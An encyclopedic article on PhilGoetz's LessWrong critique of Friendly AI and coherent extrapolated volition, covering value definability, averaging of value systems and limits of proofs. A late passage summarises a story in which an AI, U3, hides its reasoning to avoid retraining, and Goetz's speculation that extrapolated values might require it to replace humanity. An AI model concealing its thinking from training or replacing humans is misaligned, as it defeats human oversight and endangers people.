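# PhilGoetz on Holden Karnofsky's Objection That Friendly AI Is Dangerous

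## Karnofsky's objection and the post that took it up

"Holden's Objection 1: Friendliness is dangerous" is a 2012 post by the user PhilGoetz on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. PhilGoetz argued that human values are the wrong thing to build a very powerful AI around. The post was part of a dispute over the Singularity Institute (SI), a small charity that wanted the first machine far more intelligent than people to be safe. SI changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Holden" is Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors.

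On its blog, GiveWell (2010) granted that AI carries enormous risks and upsides and regretted that many people laugh the subject off, but it did not think the Singularity Institute (SI) was a strong place to give money. In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He raised three objections to SI's case for its work and a longer list of complaints about the organization. Goetz took up the first objection.

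### What SI hoped to build

Karnofsky began by restating SI's reasoning as he understood it. There is some chance that within 20 to 100 years someone will build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and it will act to get the highest score it can. Its intelligence will let it reshape the world to suit that rule, and nobody will be able to stop it. If the rule fits reasonably well with what humans want, the machine is a Friendly AI (FAI) and changes the world for the better by human standards. If not, it is an Unfriendly AI (UFAI) and in effect wipes out humanity, or worse. SI thought the second result almost automatic unless designers took great care, because people would share very few of the goals a machine could have. So it wanted a theory of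 Friendliness, to use itself or to give to whoever was going to build the first AGI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, SI's leading theorist, proposed what a Friendly AI should aim at in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), and gave examples of how a plausible rule goes wrong. An AI trained to make humans smile may end up with a utility function that tiny smiley faces satisfy, in which case it would cover the solar system with them. An AI with a reward button that users press when it pleases them may fill the solar system with ever-larger numbers representing total reward.

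The proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is a procedure for working out what people want. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, when the diamond is actually in box B. Fred chose box A, but in an obvious sense he wanted box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. CEV applies the idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. The AI would estimate what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and "had grown up farther together", and it would act where those wishes agree. The third condition can exclude things people currently want. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, then on Yudkowsky's reading the killing is not part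 of Fred's volition.

Yudkowsky knew the estimates could go wrong. He used "spread" for unpredictability in the extrapolation, "muddle" for contradictions among a person's wishes, and "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle grow too large, the young AI is supposed to stop guessing and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

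### Objection 1

Karnofsky granted, for the sake of argument, that SI had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that its utility function was Friendly. He also granted that SI believed the argument to be airtight and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. If SI then switched the machine on, he put the probability of an outcome essentially equivalent to a UFAI's at more than 90%.

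This estimate assumes SI's picture of a single machine that can remake the world. Karnofsky also doubted that picture, and his third objection contains another figure of over 90%, this one for the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals ends up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

He admitted that he had no tight argument for the first one and instead quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor with a background in cryptography. Dai feared that someone would prove an AI design safe, but that the proof or its formal definition of "safety" would turn out to be wrong. He said this happens a lot in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to do such proofs. He thought that proving an AI Friendly looked even harder, and that there wouldn't be decades to learn how.

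*Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), published by SI under its new name, MIRI, gives a good short catalog of such failures. Its first example is an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979. Rabin proved that anyone who could break it could also factor a certain large number. Mathematicians assume that factoring large numbers is hard, but nobody has proved it, so the guarantee was conditional. Then Ron Rivest pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but it covered only some of the attacks a real attacker could try. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher used a similar attack on an early version of the RSA system, relying on the error messages returned after failed attacks. Other attackers have measured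 the power a computer draws or the radiation it gives off, which security proofs usually leave out.

Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a new digital signature scheme with a four-page proof of a key theorem. The proof had an error that went undetected until 2009, when Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break.

A formal definition can also be empty. In *breaking provably secure systems* (2010), Richard Lipton recalled a researcher whose team was working hard to prove a formula that was supposed to express the security of their operating system. They hoped to finish within 24 months. Lipton proved it at the board. The formula was true of every function, so it had no bearing on their system. The researcher was not embarrassed and said they would have to find another formula.

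*Provable Security in the Real World* (Degabriele, Paterson and Watson, 2011), the review that Dai recommended, describes the general pattern, in which proofs play an important part in designing cryptographic systems but attacks can still come from outside what the proofs cover. Cryptography is also one of the more successful security fields. The LessWrong post *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?* (2012) found some hope in the study of cryptography but little progress in any other security field. It noted that even dedicated security programs such as OpenSSH and OpenSSL had shipped with flaws that opened holes in the systems running them.

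All this makes it easy to believe that a checked proof of Friendliness could be wrong. It does not get anyone to 90%. The examples are a selection of failures, with no count of the schemes that held up, and cryptographic systems have human enemies looking for the gap. (A machine searching for the highest possible score might find gaps just as well, which is more or less what happens in the smiley-face example.)

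Karnofsky thought Dai's comment understated the danger, because there are more ways to fail than it lists. The proof may contain an error. The formal definition may not capture the values the programmers intended, or it may capture them and the values themselves may be catastrophic in a way nobody foresaw. The utility function may be fine while the AI's model of the world is flawed, perhaps in its starting assumptions or in how it matches observations to predictions, and the flaw may stay hidden until the AI has greatly changed its surroundings. By SI's own arguments, a small error in any of these would probably be fatal.

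Karnofsky's figure depends heavily on that last premise, that one mistake ruins everything. If four independent things must all go right, a 56% chance of success on each gives about a 10% chance overall. Karnofsky made no such calculation, and independence is doubtful, since a team good enough to avoid one mistake is more likely to avoid the others. But the example shows that one can accept his figure without thinking the team incompetent at any single step. Someone who thinks an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a slightly worse world has no reason to accept a number that high.

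He put the most weight on the lack of feedback. Complex plans usually fail, he wrote, when nothing corrects them along the way, and SI's plan amounted to "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" without an experiment first. The cryptographic cases arguably support him better on this point than on the rate of error alone. People found the flaw in the 2007 signature scheme because it was public for two years and others could attack it, and they could then stop using it.

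In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a separate LessWrong thread on this objection, a commenter protested that nobody had proposed skipping the tests and challenged readers to find anyone who had. Another suggested that several generations of AIs that do not improve themselves, but are much better than people at finding proofs, would come first and lower the risk. Both are fair replies to the concern that a theory would be put straight into use without testing. They help less with the flawed world model, because tests before launch would tend to miss a flaw that shows only after the machine has transformed its environment.

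MIRI later conceded most of the premises. It said that nobody can be 100% certain that a formal specification of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning built on it is free of errors. It thought friendliness was much harder to specify than security, because the task requires a lot of philosophy and humans are "notoriously bad at philosophy". Its slogan for proofs was "If we prove it correct, it might work", and it added that an unproved design definitely won't. MIRI also explained that when Yudkowsky spoke of proof, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, such as the correctness of its rewrites of its own code, and not about its behavior in the physical world. If so, SI seems never to have quite promised the airtight argument for a Friendly utility function in Karnofsky's scenario, and the choice of values has even less proof behind it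 than that scenario assumed.

Karnofsky acknowledged that Objection 1 does not by itself show that SI was making things worse. Up to that point, he said, he had argued only that Friendliness theory could reduce the danger by a limited amount. His claim that SI added to the danger depended on his second objection, that SI was neglecting "tool" AI, which displays options without acting on them.

### Goetz's list

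Goetz had mentioned in a comment that he had made arguments of this kind before, and Nick Beckstead, who had reviewed a draft of Karnofsky's critique, asked for links. "I should put up or shut up", Goetz wrote, and he responded with the post, an annotated list of his earlier posts and comments with some new paragraphs for arguments he had never written down. He left out Karnofsky's second objection because he had raised it only in comments he couldn't easily find and in a critique he had sent by email. Because the post began as a reply to a request for links, it is compressed, and many entries give the conclusion of a longer piece in two or three sentences. Goetz considered one older paragraph critical but described it as "painfully obscure, as if written by Kant".

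He sorted the material under three claims: that the concept of human values cannot be defined in the way Friendly AI presupposes, that preserving human values would be pointless even if they existed, and that enforcing them would do harm. The main harm would be to stop better values from ever evolving, which he called the most important objection.

The claims work as fallback positions, so a reader who rejects one still has to deal with the next. They are somewhat in tension, because if human values don't exist, it is hard to see what an AI would be enforcing. The natural way to reconcile them is to say that a project like SI's would have to write down *something* and call it human values, and that enforcing it would cause the harm.

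### Whether this is Karnofsky's objection

One commenter told Goetz that the post had little to do with Objection 1. According to the commenter, Karnofsky's point is that people cannot be expected to implement a Friendly utility function safely even if they had one, because they have never reliably built complicated systems without bugs on the first try and their proofs have been wrong before. Goetz was instead attacking the idea of Friendliness itself on ethical grounds.

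The commenter is mostly right. Karnofsky doubts that SI can build an AI that follows human values, while Goetz doubts that those values are worth enforcing, or that a definite, shared set of them exists. If SI had flawless proofs, a perfect world model and a century of safe testing, most of the risk in Karnofsky's 90% estimate would go away, but Goetz's main worry would get worse, because the machine would then enforce human values without error. If Goetz is wrong and human values are definite, shared and worth keeping, Karnofsky would still have little reason to change his estimate.

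Karnofsky and Goetz mean different things by a bad outcome. Karnofsky was counting results about as bad as a UFAI's, which in SI's account means roughly the end of humanity. Goetz most feared a future that could be full of people living well by present human standards, but where nothing better could develop. Under Karnofsky's definition, that future might well count as a success.

Karnofsky's objection and Goetz's post overlap at one point, in Karnofsky's list of ways to fail. Karnofsky noticed that Dai's ambiguous phrase about a wrong formalization might cover values that are "correctly implemented but are themselves catastrophic". He said that he would be highly concerned about this as well as about faulty implementation, but he gave no example and did not return to it. Goetz's third claim can be read as an attempt to fill this gap by explaining how an AI could do exactly what its designers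 intended and still cause a disaster. To count toward Objection 1 as Karnofsky framed it, though, the disaster would have to be comparable to extinction, and Goetz would need to argue for that too.

Yudkowsky had separated the two questions eight years earlier. In his essay, he divided the work into keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself, choosing "something nice to do with the AI", and designing a framework that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He thought the framework was the hardest part and the choice of something nice was about midway in difficulty. He also complained that people would give that choice most of their attention because it is the easiest part to argue about, and compared this to planning the victory party before the revolution. Goetz's post is open to that complaint. But Yudkowsky also wrote that a project can fail just as easily on the last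 step as on the first, and that most revolutions that succeed then fail at being nice.

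## Whether human values can be defined

With CEV, the AI works out human values from people as they are, so its designers don't have to list them. The designers still have to tell it which parts of a person's behavior show what the person wants and which come from ignorance or bad reasoning. Goetz's first claim is that no boundary separates the two. He argued for this in several posts, some more convincing than others.

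### Errors and values

In *Human errors, human values*, Goetz compares the wish to punish with the wish for sex. Many people want criminals punished even when a painless and cheaper method would prevent the crime. This wish may have evolved because it reduced crime, and most of Goetz's readers agreed that it is an error of judgment now that we can reduce crime by better means. The wish for sex evolved because it led to children, and there are more efficient ways to have children than "going out to bars every evening for ten years", yet hardly anyone thinks we should erase it. So people are not applying one rule to both cases, and Goetz saw no point in designing an AI around human values until somebody has a general procedure for telling a value from an error.

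Goetz also cited a logic that two computer scientists published in 2009, which let a computer justify not pushing one person in front of a trolley to save five. They thought they had shown how a machine could make moral decisions, but Goetz thought they had crippled a reasoning system with human irrationality. Another example was Yudkowsky's argument that torturing one person for 50 years is better than putting a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye of each of an unimaginably large number of people. Most people choose the specks. Yudkowsky called this an error, but some of his readers said that rounding tiny harms down to zero is one of our values.

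One commenter did offer a procedure for finding mistaken intuitions. If two situations are exactly analogous but our intuitions about them differ, one of the intuitions is an error. John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people design a society without knowing which member of it they will be, uses a symmetry of this kind. But the commenter admitted that we have to decide which symmetries outrank which intuitions. Utilitarians rank the analogy between flipping a switch and pushing a man above the intuition that we shouldn't push him. Other people do the reverse, so the procedure doesn't resolve the original disagreement.

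To tell values from mistakes, CEV uses a different procedure, which Goetz did not discuss in that post. Yudkowsky treats a wish as a mistake if the person would drop it after learning more and thinking better. The purpose a wish evolved to serve gets no special weight. Adults who learn why sex evolved still want it, so it counts as a value. Someone who learns that a punishment prevents no crime may stop wanting it, but if they still want the guilty to suffer, that wish also counts as a value, even if it is ugly.

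Some errors are easy to spot this way. Suppose 1% of patients have a cancer, and a test detects 80% of cases but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has only about a 7% chance of having the cancer. People tend to guess much higher, but because they were trying to get the right number, they have no reason to defend the guess once they see the arithmetic. Goetz's claim that there is no principled distinction is therefore too strong. It still holds when nobody can say how the person would react, or when the reaction depends on how they are told about the error.

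His example is a stronger objection to a later alternative to CEV. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* questions whether extrapolation converges and turns to evolutionary science to explain what people value and where they go wrong. Any such explanation that uses evolved purpose as its standard has to show why contraception is not a malfunction.

### Caring less about later

In *Values vs. parameters* (2011), Goetz asked, *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?* People usually care less about an event the further away in time it is. Yudkowsky had said that we should use human values without this discounting. His position treats discounting as a parameter, a setting for applying our values. But when Goetz argued that exponential discounting leads to not caring about the future, many readers answered that anyone who does care must have a different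 utility function. Their answer treats discounting as part of the values.

Whether a person discounts the future matters so much over long periods that it is hard to see the choice as a small adjustment to the same values. If their concern falls by 3% with each year of delay, an event a thousand years away gets about one seventeen-trillionth of the weight of the same event today. Without discounting, the two events count equally.

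A commenter replied that his own discounting was instrumental, not an ultimate value. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) describe how that could be true, using a model of a perfectly patient agent who has only noisy forecasts of how good future events will be. The noisier the forecast, the more the agent moves its estimate toward its prior expectation. If that expectation is zero, the estimate is the forecast multiplied by *v*/(*v* + *kt*), where *v* is the variance of the prior, *t* is the delay and *kt* is the variance of the noise. If the two variances are equal at ten years, an event ten years away gets half weight and one thirty years away gets a quarter. The agent looks impatient, but better forecasts would make the discounting disappear without any change in its values.

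In that model, the condition "if we knew more" should remove discounting. Another person might make the same choices because they care less about later events. Goetz is right that we may not be able to tell the two cases apart from choices alone, but that doesn't mean there is no difference. He also proposed a test, under which anything mathematically wrong is an error and not a value. He thought that only exponential discounting or no discounting passes, but a commenter disputed this. Whichever of them is right, Goetz conceded by proposing the test that we can sometimes separate errors from values.

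### Individuals and groups

Goetz next asked whose values an AI should look for. He distinguished between values that maximize an evolved creature's reproductive fitness, those that maximize a society's fitness, and those of a rational optimizer who has chosen to maximize social utility. For example, a soldier in a losing battle may do best for his own descendants by running, while his society needs him to stay, and someone who cares about everyone's welfare might prefer to end the war. Goetz thought that social ethics is inherently dishonest, because deceiving people is often the most effective way to get them to serve the common good.

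Goetz also argued from group selection, the idea that traits can spread because they help the groups that carry them. If some human values evolved this way, he argued, making individuals more rational may help them serve themselves at the group's expense, and so "diminish the degree to which humans embody human values". This directly challenges CEV, which asks what people would want if they thought better.

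His *Group selection update* uses flowering plants as evidence that such selection happens. Species that can fertilize themselves split into new species faster than species that can't, but they also go extinct much faster. A commenter corrected the post's inequality, pointing out that plants that can't fertilize themselves hold their share only if their net growth rate (species formation minus extinction) exceeds the self-fertilizers' net rate plus the rate at which lineages switch to self-fertilizing. If so, selection between species preserves a trait that individual plants keep losing.

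Another commenter objected that biologists mostly argue about groups within a species. Such groups exchange members, and about one migrant per generation is enough to make most group selection ineffective. Goetz replied with passages in which prominent biologists, including Richard Dawkins, used "group selection" for species as well. His point about the terminology is reasonable, but human tribes exchange members, so the plants are weak evidence about people. In a note on LessWrong's wiki entry *Group Selection*, he complained that people use arguments against the genetic evolution of altruism to dismiss cultural selection for things like religion.

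The biology remains disputed. In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, Pinker (2012) wrote that group selection makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. In *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, Wilson (2017) quotes many biologists' view that selection through relatives and selection at several levels are two ways to calculate the same genetic change. But a value's origin doesn't determine where an AI would find it. Even if loyalty spread because loyal groups won wars, it is still in the minds of loyal people. The argument works better for culture, where courts and priests may keep up a useful rule that no one in the society understands. An AI that extrapolated each person separately could lose the rule's effect even if no one had objected to it.

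### A network without a bottom

*Only humans can have human values*, Goetz's longest argument, opens by complaining that philosophers treat a person's values like the axioms of geometry, as fixed statements to reason from. Brains don't separate values from reasoning in this way. For example, a moth that steers by keeping a constant angle to the moon will circle a lamp, and it makes no sense to ask whether the moth believes the lamp is the moon or prefers that angle.

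He also tells an allegedly true story about a psychology professor who paced while lecturing. His students looked interested when he moved to the left side of the room and bored when he moved to the right. By the end of the semester he was giving the whole lecture from the front left corner, and he was surprised when they asked him why. Goetz thinks it would be wrong to call this either a bias toward the left or a preference for attentive students.

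PhilGoetz concludes that a value consists of knowledge, reasoning procedures and an environment. Changing any of them changes the value, and extrapolation changes all three. He argues that assigning probabilities to the possible readings doesn't help, because one ambiguous case carries no information about how to settle another. On this view, the only sure way to produce something with human values is to produce more humans.

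Michael Vassar answered in the comments that a Friendly AI doesn't need to like sugary tastes, only to like us experiencing them. Goetz said he had meant AIs that hold human values themselves, which he thought was a much safer plan. But this wasn't SI's plan, so the conclusion in his title mostly doesn't apply to it. The ambiguity still matters, because an AI that serves human values has to know what they are. Robin Hanson, an economist, said a key hard problem is judging systematically which features of ourselves should last.

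Goetz's summary is milder than his title. He grants that we have some information about how human values extend beyond humans, but says that the range of value systems consistent with human values widens as the agent becomes less like us and its environment less like ours. This makes the definability of human values a matter of degree. Even if many readings of human values were defensible, an AI could still rule out covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces.

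In the 2012 post he applied the network idea to terminal values, the things people want for their own sake. He wrote that the brain learns values as numbers spread among neurons, in a network whose parts developed together, so none of them is fundamental. A person might want money for security, security for the sake of a family, and a family partly because it makes the work that earns the money worthwhile.

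One commenter replied that the split between terminal and instrumental values applies to any goal-directed agent, however it works inside. Goetz had made a similar point under *Human errors, human values*, where he wrote that any system able to choose between any two outcomes ranks all outcomes and is therefore utilitarian. This isn't quite right, since someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A can choose between any two outcomes without having a ranking. Even a consistent ranking only describes choices. Stuart Armstrong, who works on how machines could learn values, has explained that nobody can infer preferences from actions without assumptions about how rational the person is. The same behavior fits someone who pursues a goal well and someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. The commenter's point is true of agents in general, but it doesn't determine which values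 a particular person would keep if their beliefs changed, as CEV requires.

### Caring about the world after death

Goetz also argued that the usual view of evolved terminal goals gives people no reason to care about the future after their deaths. An agent whose goals all describe its own states cannot have preferences about situations where it doesn't exist. He wrote that evolved terminal goals involve either ourselves, in which case nobody can compute the utility function after we die, or our genes, in which case they are our bodies' goals and our conscious minds regard them as errors. But he did want to affect the distant future, so he concluded that SI's whole approach to goals must be wrong.

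The first premise is sound, but the second confuses why a desire evolved with what it is about. As a commenter replied, evolved goals can concern other people and the state of the world. A mother's love for her daughter may have evolved because it helped spread copies of her genes, but she wants her daughter to do well, and she can act on that by making a will. She evaluates the future while she is alive. Goetz thought people can care about the future because their abstract values don't have to refer to themselves. That is a good answer, and a terminal value doesn't have to refer to the person who holds it either.

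### The blue box

The best reply to Goetz's network argument came from a defender of CEV, who adapted Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond. In this version, a person who wants the diamond asks for a blue box, but the diamond is in a red one. If the AI gives them the red box, it has corrected their belief about where the diamond is and kept their value. An opponent said that a powerful AI could put a diamond in a new box and paint it blue, and the defender agreed that extrapolated values would recommend this. If opening the blue box would kill the person horribly, keeping it from them would hardly go against what they wanted.

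Another commenter noted that the person may not value the diamond either, but the wealth it would bring or the things they could buy. The opponent then pointed out that people don't know which of their values are terminal, and suggested that perhaps they like blue boxes because their ancestors could always trade one to a jeweler for food. The defender replied that extrapolation is meant to untangle such things, and the opponent conceded the point.

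The concession was probably too quick. Suppose the person has no belief about what is in the box and simply likes blue ones, as the professor came to like his corner. Then there is no mistake to correct. If they heard about the jeweler, they might lose interest, or they might say they like blue boxes anyway, as people do about sex. Extrapolation can still give an answer if the reaction is predictable. But if the reaction depends on who tells the story and when, the designers of the procedure are choosing the person's values instead of finding them. Goetz's case depends heavily on how much of what people care about is like this, which nobody in the thread estimated.

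### The order of arguments

A LessWrong user called Marcello had raised this problem in 2008. The arguments a person comes to trust may depend on the order in which they hear them and on their mood at the time, so small differences could lead the extrapolation to very different values. When a commenter repeated the objection under Goetz's post, another answered that it no longer applies once the person knows about such effects, because most people don't want values that depend on the order of arguments and will keep reflecting until their values are stable.

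The commenter offered this only as a hypothesis, and it shows at most that reflection stops somewhere. The same person can reflect in two different ways and reach different conclusions, each time content with the result and convinced that the other is a mistake.

Yudkowsky answered Marcello that a Friendly AI should act only where the results agree. The AI could, for example, run through the arguments in many orders and use only the conclusions common to all of them. This avoids an arbitrary choice but may leave the AI with little to do. The LessWrong user orthonormal was willing to accept some arbitrariness. In orthonormal's example, a thousand copies of the AI researcher Paul Christiano live together in comfort and discuss what to do with the universe until a large supermajority backs a plan. Slightly different versions of the setup could lead to different plans, but orthonormal would consider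 a random pick among them a pretty good outcome.

Similarly, a commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* thinks researchers should treat learning human values like a soft science, with cautious experiments, rather than as a search for the one true utility function. This is a good answer to someone who fears that ambiguity must end in disaster. But it gives up the idea that there is one correct extrapolation to find, which Goetz was attacking.

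### Constitutions and pronouns

Goetz returned to the problem in 2025, in a comment on Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. In the story, the company OpenEye trains an AI, U3, to follow a constitution, a written statement of principles. U3 hides its philosophical thinking because training would force it to conform again. According to Goetz, AI safety relies on the belief that this cannot happen if the constitution and the AI's goals are the same.

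Goetz saw several problems with that belief. A constitution is written in human language, which is ambiguous. A committee has to agree on it, so it will contain partly contradictory values, and people who have to state their values in front of others state the ones they aspire to. He suggested anonymous proposals and votes, though he wasn't sure this would be an improvement. He also thought some aspirational values would destroy us if anyone carried them out, and that even our real values might, citing low birth rates in most Western nations. In an earlier comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had said that one of the field's assumptions was an ancient Greek theory of language, in which words have coherent meanings with clear and stable boundaries. He thought this and the other assumptions came from over-simplifying problems so that linear methods could handle them.

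The points about committees and ambiguity are plausible, and they apply to any written list of values. They apply less to CEV, because it starts from people rather than a document. Goetz added that he would not be surprised if the correct extrapolation of a long list of human values morally required U3 to replace humanity. He didn't derive this from any particular list. His claim also depends on there being a correct extrapolation, although he had earlier called putting human values into an AI an ill-posed problem with no complete solution.

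Another later post, *De Dicto and De Se Reference Matters for Alignment*, adds the difficulty of determining what the word "human" refers to inside a human value. If Jamal wants to marry the prettiest girl in the county, he may have a particular woman in mind (*de re*), or he may want whoever fits the description (*de dicto*). A third kind of reference, *de se*, refers to the thinker, like the word "me".

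Goetz imagines an AI that uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer human values from behavior. The AI sees that humans care mostly about humans, which it could interpret in three ways. Humans might just happen to value this one species, but Goetz thinks the AI would find that too great a coincidence to believe. They might value whatever meets some standard, which an AI might meet better than they do. Or they might value their own kind, in which case an AI that copied the value would care about AIs. Goetz thinks the third interpretation is the most likely.

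A reply to the LessWrong version, *On my AI Fable, and the importance of de re, de dicto*, denied that this is an actual problem for inverse reinforcement learning. Charlie Steiner explained that the method infers what a human wants in terms of a model of the world, and the AI can then choose actions to bring that about. Goetz answered that a robot that has only learned what humans want is not yet aligned. Another reader asked whether AIs could come to value humans as people value their children.

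The post changes Goetz's case less than its alarming scenarios suggest, and it softens one part. He had concluded that only humans can have human values, but in the post he wrote that it is not obvious whether an AI could hold a working copy of them with the references changed, and that inverse reinforcement learning might be the only method with a chance. Steiner's reply, like Vassar's, fits SI's plan better, because CEV doesn't ask the AI to adopt anyone's "me". The AI's designers would direct it toward humans from the start, though they would still have to decide which beings count as human and whether that includes descendants who have greatly altered themselves.

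## Whether different people's values can be combined

Even if an AI could work out what each person would want after learning more and thinking better, it would still have to apply several billion answers to one world. Goetz argued that some of these wants can never be satisfied together, and that averaging them would produce a value system worse than the originals.

### The longest yacht

Goetz took his first argument from the memoirs of two Hollywood figures, George Hamilton and Bob Evans. Some of the rich people in these books want beautiful things, such as antique cars, and can enjoy them in private. Others want to outrank people, for example by being able to check into a famous hotel at three in the morning and have the head chef brought from home to cook them a five-course meal. They want their yacht to be longer than anyone else's, whatever its actual length.

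Goetz called a value positional if it depends on how something ranks against similar things, and non-positional if it depends on the thing's own properties. For example, an AI can give everybody a long yacht but can't give everybody the longest one. He concluded that human values already differ as much as values can. He wrote that, to an AI trying to please everyone, mutually satisfiable values held by humans and by gas clouds in Antares would be more like each other than either would be like the wish to be admired most.

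This argument wrongly equates "non-positional" with "mutually satisfiable". An AI that wants all matter turned into paperclips values paperclips for their own properties, yet its goal would conflict with other people's values much more than a vain actor's would. Goetz's evidence is also thin. He thought the very rich show what everyone would want without constraints, but a commenter replied that people who become celebrities are probably unusually obsessed with status.

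Another commenter replied that positional values can also be satisfied together, citing an argument by the economist David Friedman. In *The Economics of Status*, Friedman recalled that at Harvard everyone was "at the top of his own ladder". The drama students were sure that they were the most important people at the university and that everyone else was there to be their audience. The politics students were just as sure that they were the most important. A male nurse may have a low-status job and also be King of the Middle Kingdom in a medieval re-enactment society, without lowering the status of the doctors.

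Friedman admitted one of the limits of his argument in the comments on the original post, *The Economics of Status* (2006). A reader pointed out that a man who loses a girl to a higher-status rival can't easily invent another girl. Friedman agreed that status depends partly on how others see you, and that for any one man the supply of women is fixed. But he thought people could still get pleasure from status by paying more attention to the circles where they have it.

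*Fragmented status doesn't help* objects more generally that within each circle, anyone who moves up pushes someone else down. Having more circles might still raise the total, but that depends on what people care about. Suppose 100 people split from one circle into ten circles of ten. On average, each person now has 4.5 people above them and 4.5 below, instead of 49.5 of each. That is good if they mind having people above them and bad if they enjoy having people below them. If they care about what fraction of the others they beat, the average stays at one half.

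Goetz's readers suggested that an AI could fill the low ranks with human-like robots, or give everyone a volcano lair and two dozen minions. Goetz answered that status requires some people to rank low, so an AI that removed this requirement would be replacing the value with another. One reader thought that an extrapolated Elizabeth Taylor would understand that not everyone can have high status and would accept a compromise. Such a compromise is probably the best an AI could do. Some wishes would go unmet, but it could still be worthwhile, as a sports league is even though some wishes go unmet there too.

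### Averaging

In *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, Goetz represents a value system as a network. Each value *i* has a strength *v*ᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how firmly the person holds it. Each pair of values has a weight *w*ᵢⱼ between −1 and 1, which says how far the two recommend the same behavior. The environment fixes the weights, so they are the same for everyone. The system's internal conflict is

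IC = −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ *v*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs. Holding two values that pull in opposite directions raises the number, and holding two that support each other lowers it.

Averaging everyone's strengths gives value *i* the mean strength *m*ᵢ, and the averaged system has a conflict of −Σ *w*ᵢⱼ *m*ᵢ *m*ⱼ. Goetz compared this with a patchwork system, built by choosing a person at random for each value and copying that person's strength. Since the choices are independent, the expected product of two strengths is *m*ᵢ *m*ⱼ, so the patchwork has the same expected conflict as the averaged system. Goetz argued that real people's values should fit together better than a random patchwork, because evolution or reflection has removed some of the contradictions. If so, the averaged system has more conflict than real systems have on average.

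The algebra is correct, and the assumption is plausible (Goetz noted that he seldom meets loggers who are animal-rights activists). But he overstates the result in his 2012 summary, where he describes the averaged system as having more conflict than *any* of the originals. Suppose two values support each other with a weight of 1. One person holds both at full strength and scores −1, while another holds neither and scores 0. Their average holds each value at one half and scores −1/4, which is worse than the mean score of −1/2 but better than the second person's score. Nobody in this example has contradictory values, and the average scores poorly only because it holds both values weakly.

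Goetz also argued that averaged value systems are unstable. In his example, A and B support each other, B and C support each other, and A and C conflict, all at full weight. One person holds only B and C, another holds only A and B, and each scores −1. Averaging their values puts A and C at half strength and gives a score of −0.75, and raising A to full strength lowers the score to −1. An agent with the averaged values would therefore tend to drift away from them. The original two systems are only barely stable, since the first person could adopt A without changing the score.

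The 2012 summary describes averaging the parameters of many networks, which could include the weights. This example, which is not Goetz's, shows how averaging the weights could create a real contradiction. Ann, Ben and Cal each answer yes (1) or no (−1) to a school, a road and a park. Each person's weight for a pair of projects is the product of their two answers, so it is 1 if they think the answers should match and −1 if they think they should differ. The energy of a set of answers is minus the sum, over the three pairs, of the weight times the two answers.

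| | School and road | School and park | Road and park | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (yes, yes, no) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Ben (yes, no, yes) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Cal (no, yes, yes) | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Average | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

Each person's answers satisfy all three of their own weights. The averaged weights require every pair of answers to differ, which is impossible with three questions and two possible answers. The best choices each violate the weight on one pair, and Ann's, Ben's and Cal's plans are tied. Voting has a similar problem, since one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

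Averaging doesn't always do this. If one person says yes to everything and another wants only the school, their average has weights of 0, 0 and 1, so the only remaining preference is that the road and the park get the same answer. The average's lowest energy is −1, which is worse by Goetz's measure than the −3 of each original, but this is because its preferences are weaker, not because they conflict.

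Peter de Blanc asked why anyone should want to minimize this number. Goetz replied that he prefers value systems that don't usually contradict themselves, and that those with high conflict resemble conservative religious values. A commenter objected that he prefers bread that is large and cheap, but large loaves cost more, so in Goetz's model his values conflict. He thought it obvious that he should keep both preferences and make the best trade-off, rather than start preferring small loaves or expensive ones. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that wants only paperclips has a very consistent value system.

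Goetz answered that he was thinking of moral rules, such as those of someone trying to be both a soldier and a Christian who turns the other cheek. He conceded that this part of his model needed more justification, and later added that it is too simple to say that more consistency is always better. One reader went further and suggested that averaging might improve some values. In the abortion dispute, one side thinks that abortion is terrible and that banning it is no great hardship for women, while the other side thinks the reverse. Someone who takes both the fetus and the hardship seriously has more internal conflict than either side, but may have escaped the bias that makes all the considerations seem to point the same way.

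### Whether CEV averages

Goetz chose averaging because numerous people had suggested it as a way to implement CEV. Yudkowsky had described CEV differently, writing that coherence is not a simple majority vote and that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. If a group's influence were its size multiplied by the strength of its preference, each person in the smaller group would have to care six times as much, but Yudkowsky gave no formula. He did say it should be easier to counter agreement than to create it, and that preventing something should take less agreement than steering humanity toward a narrow goal.

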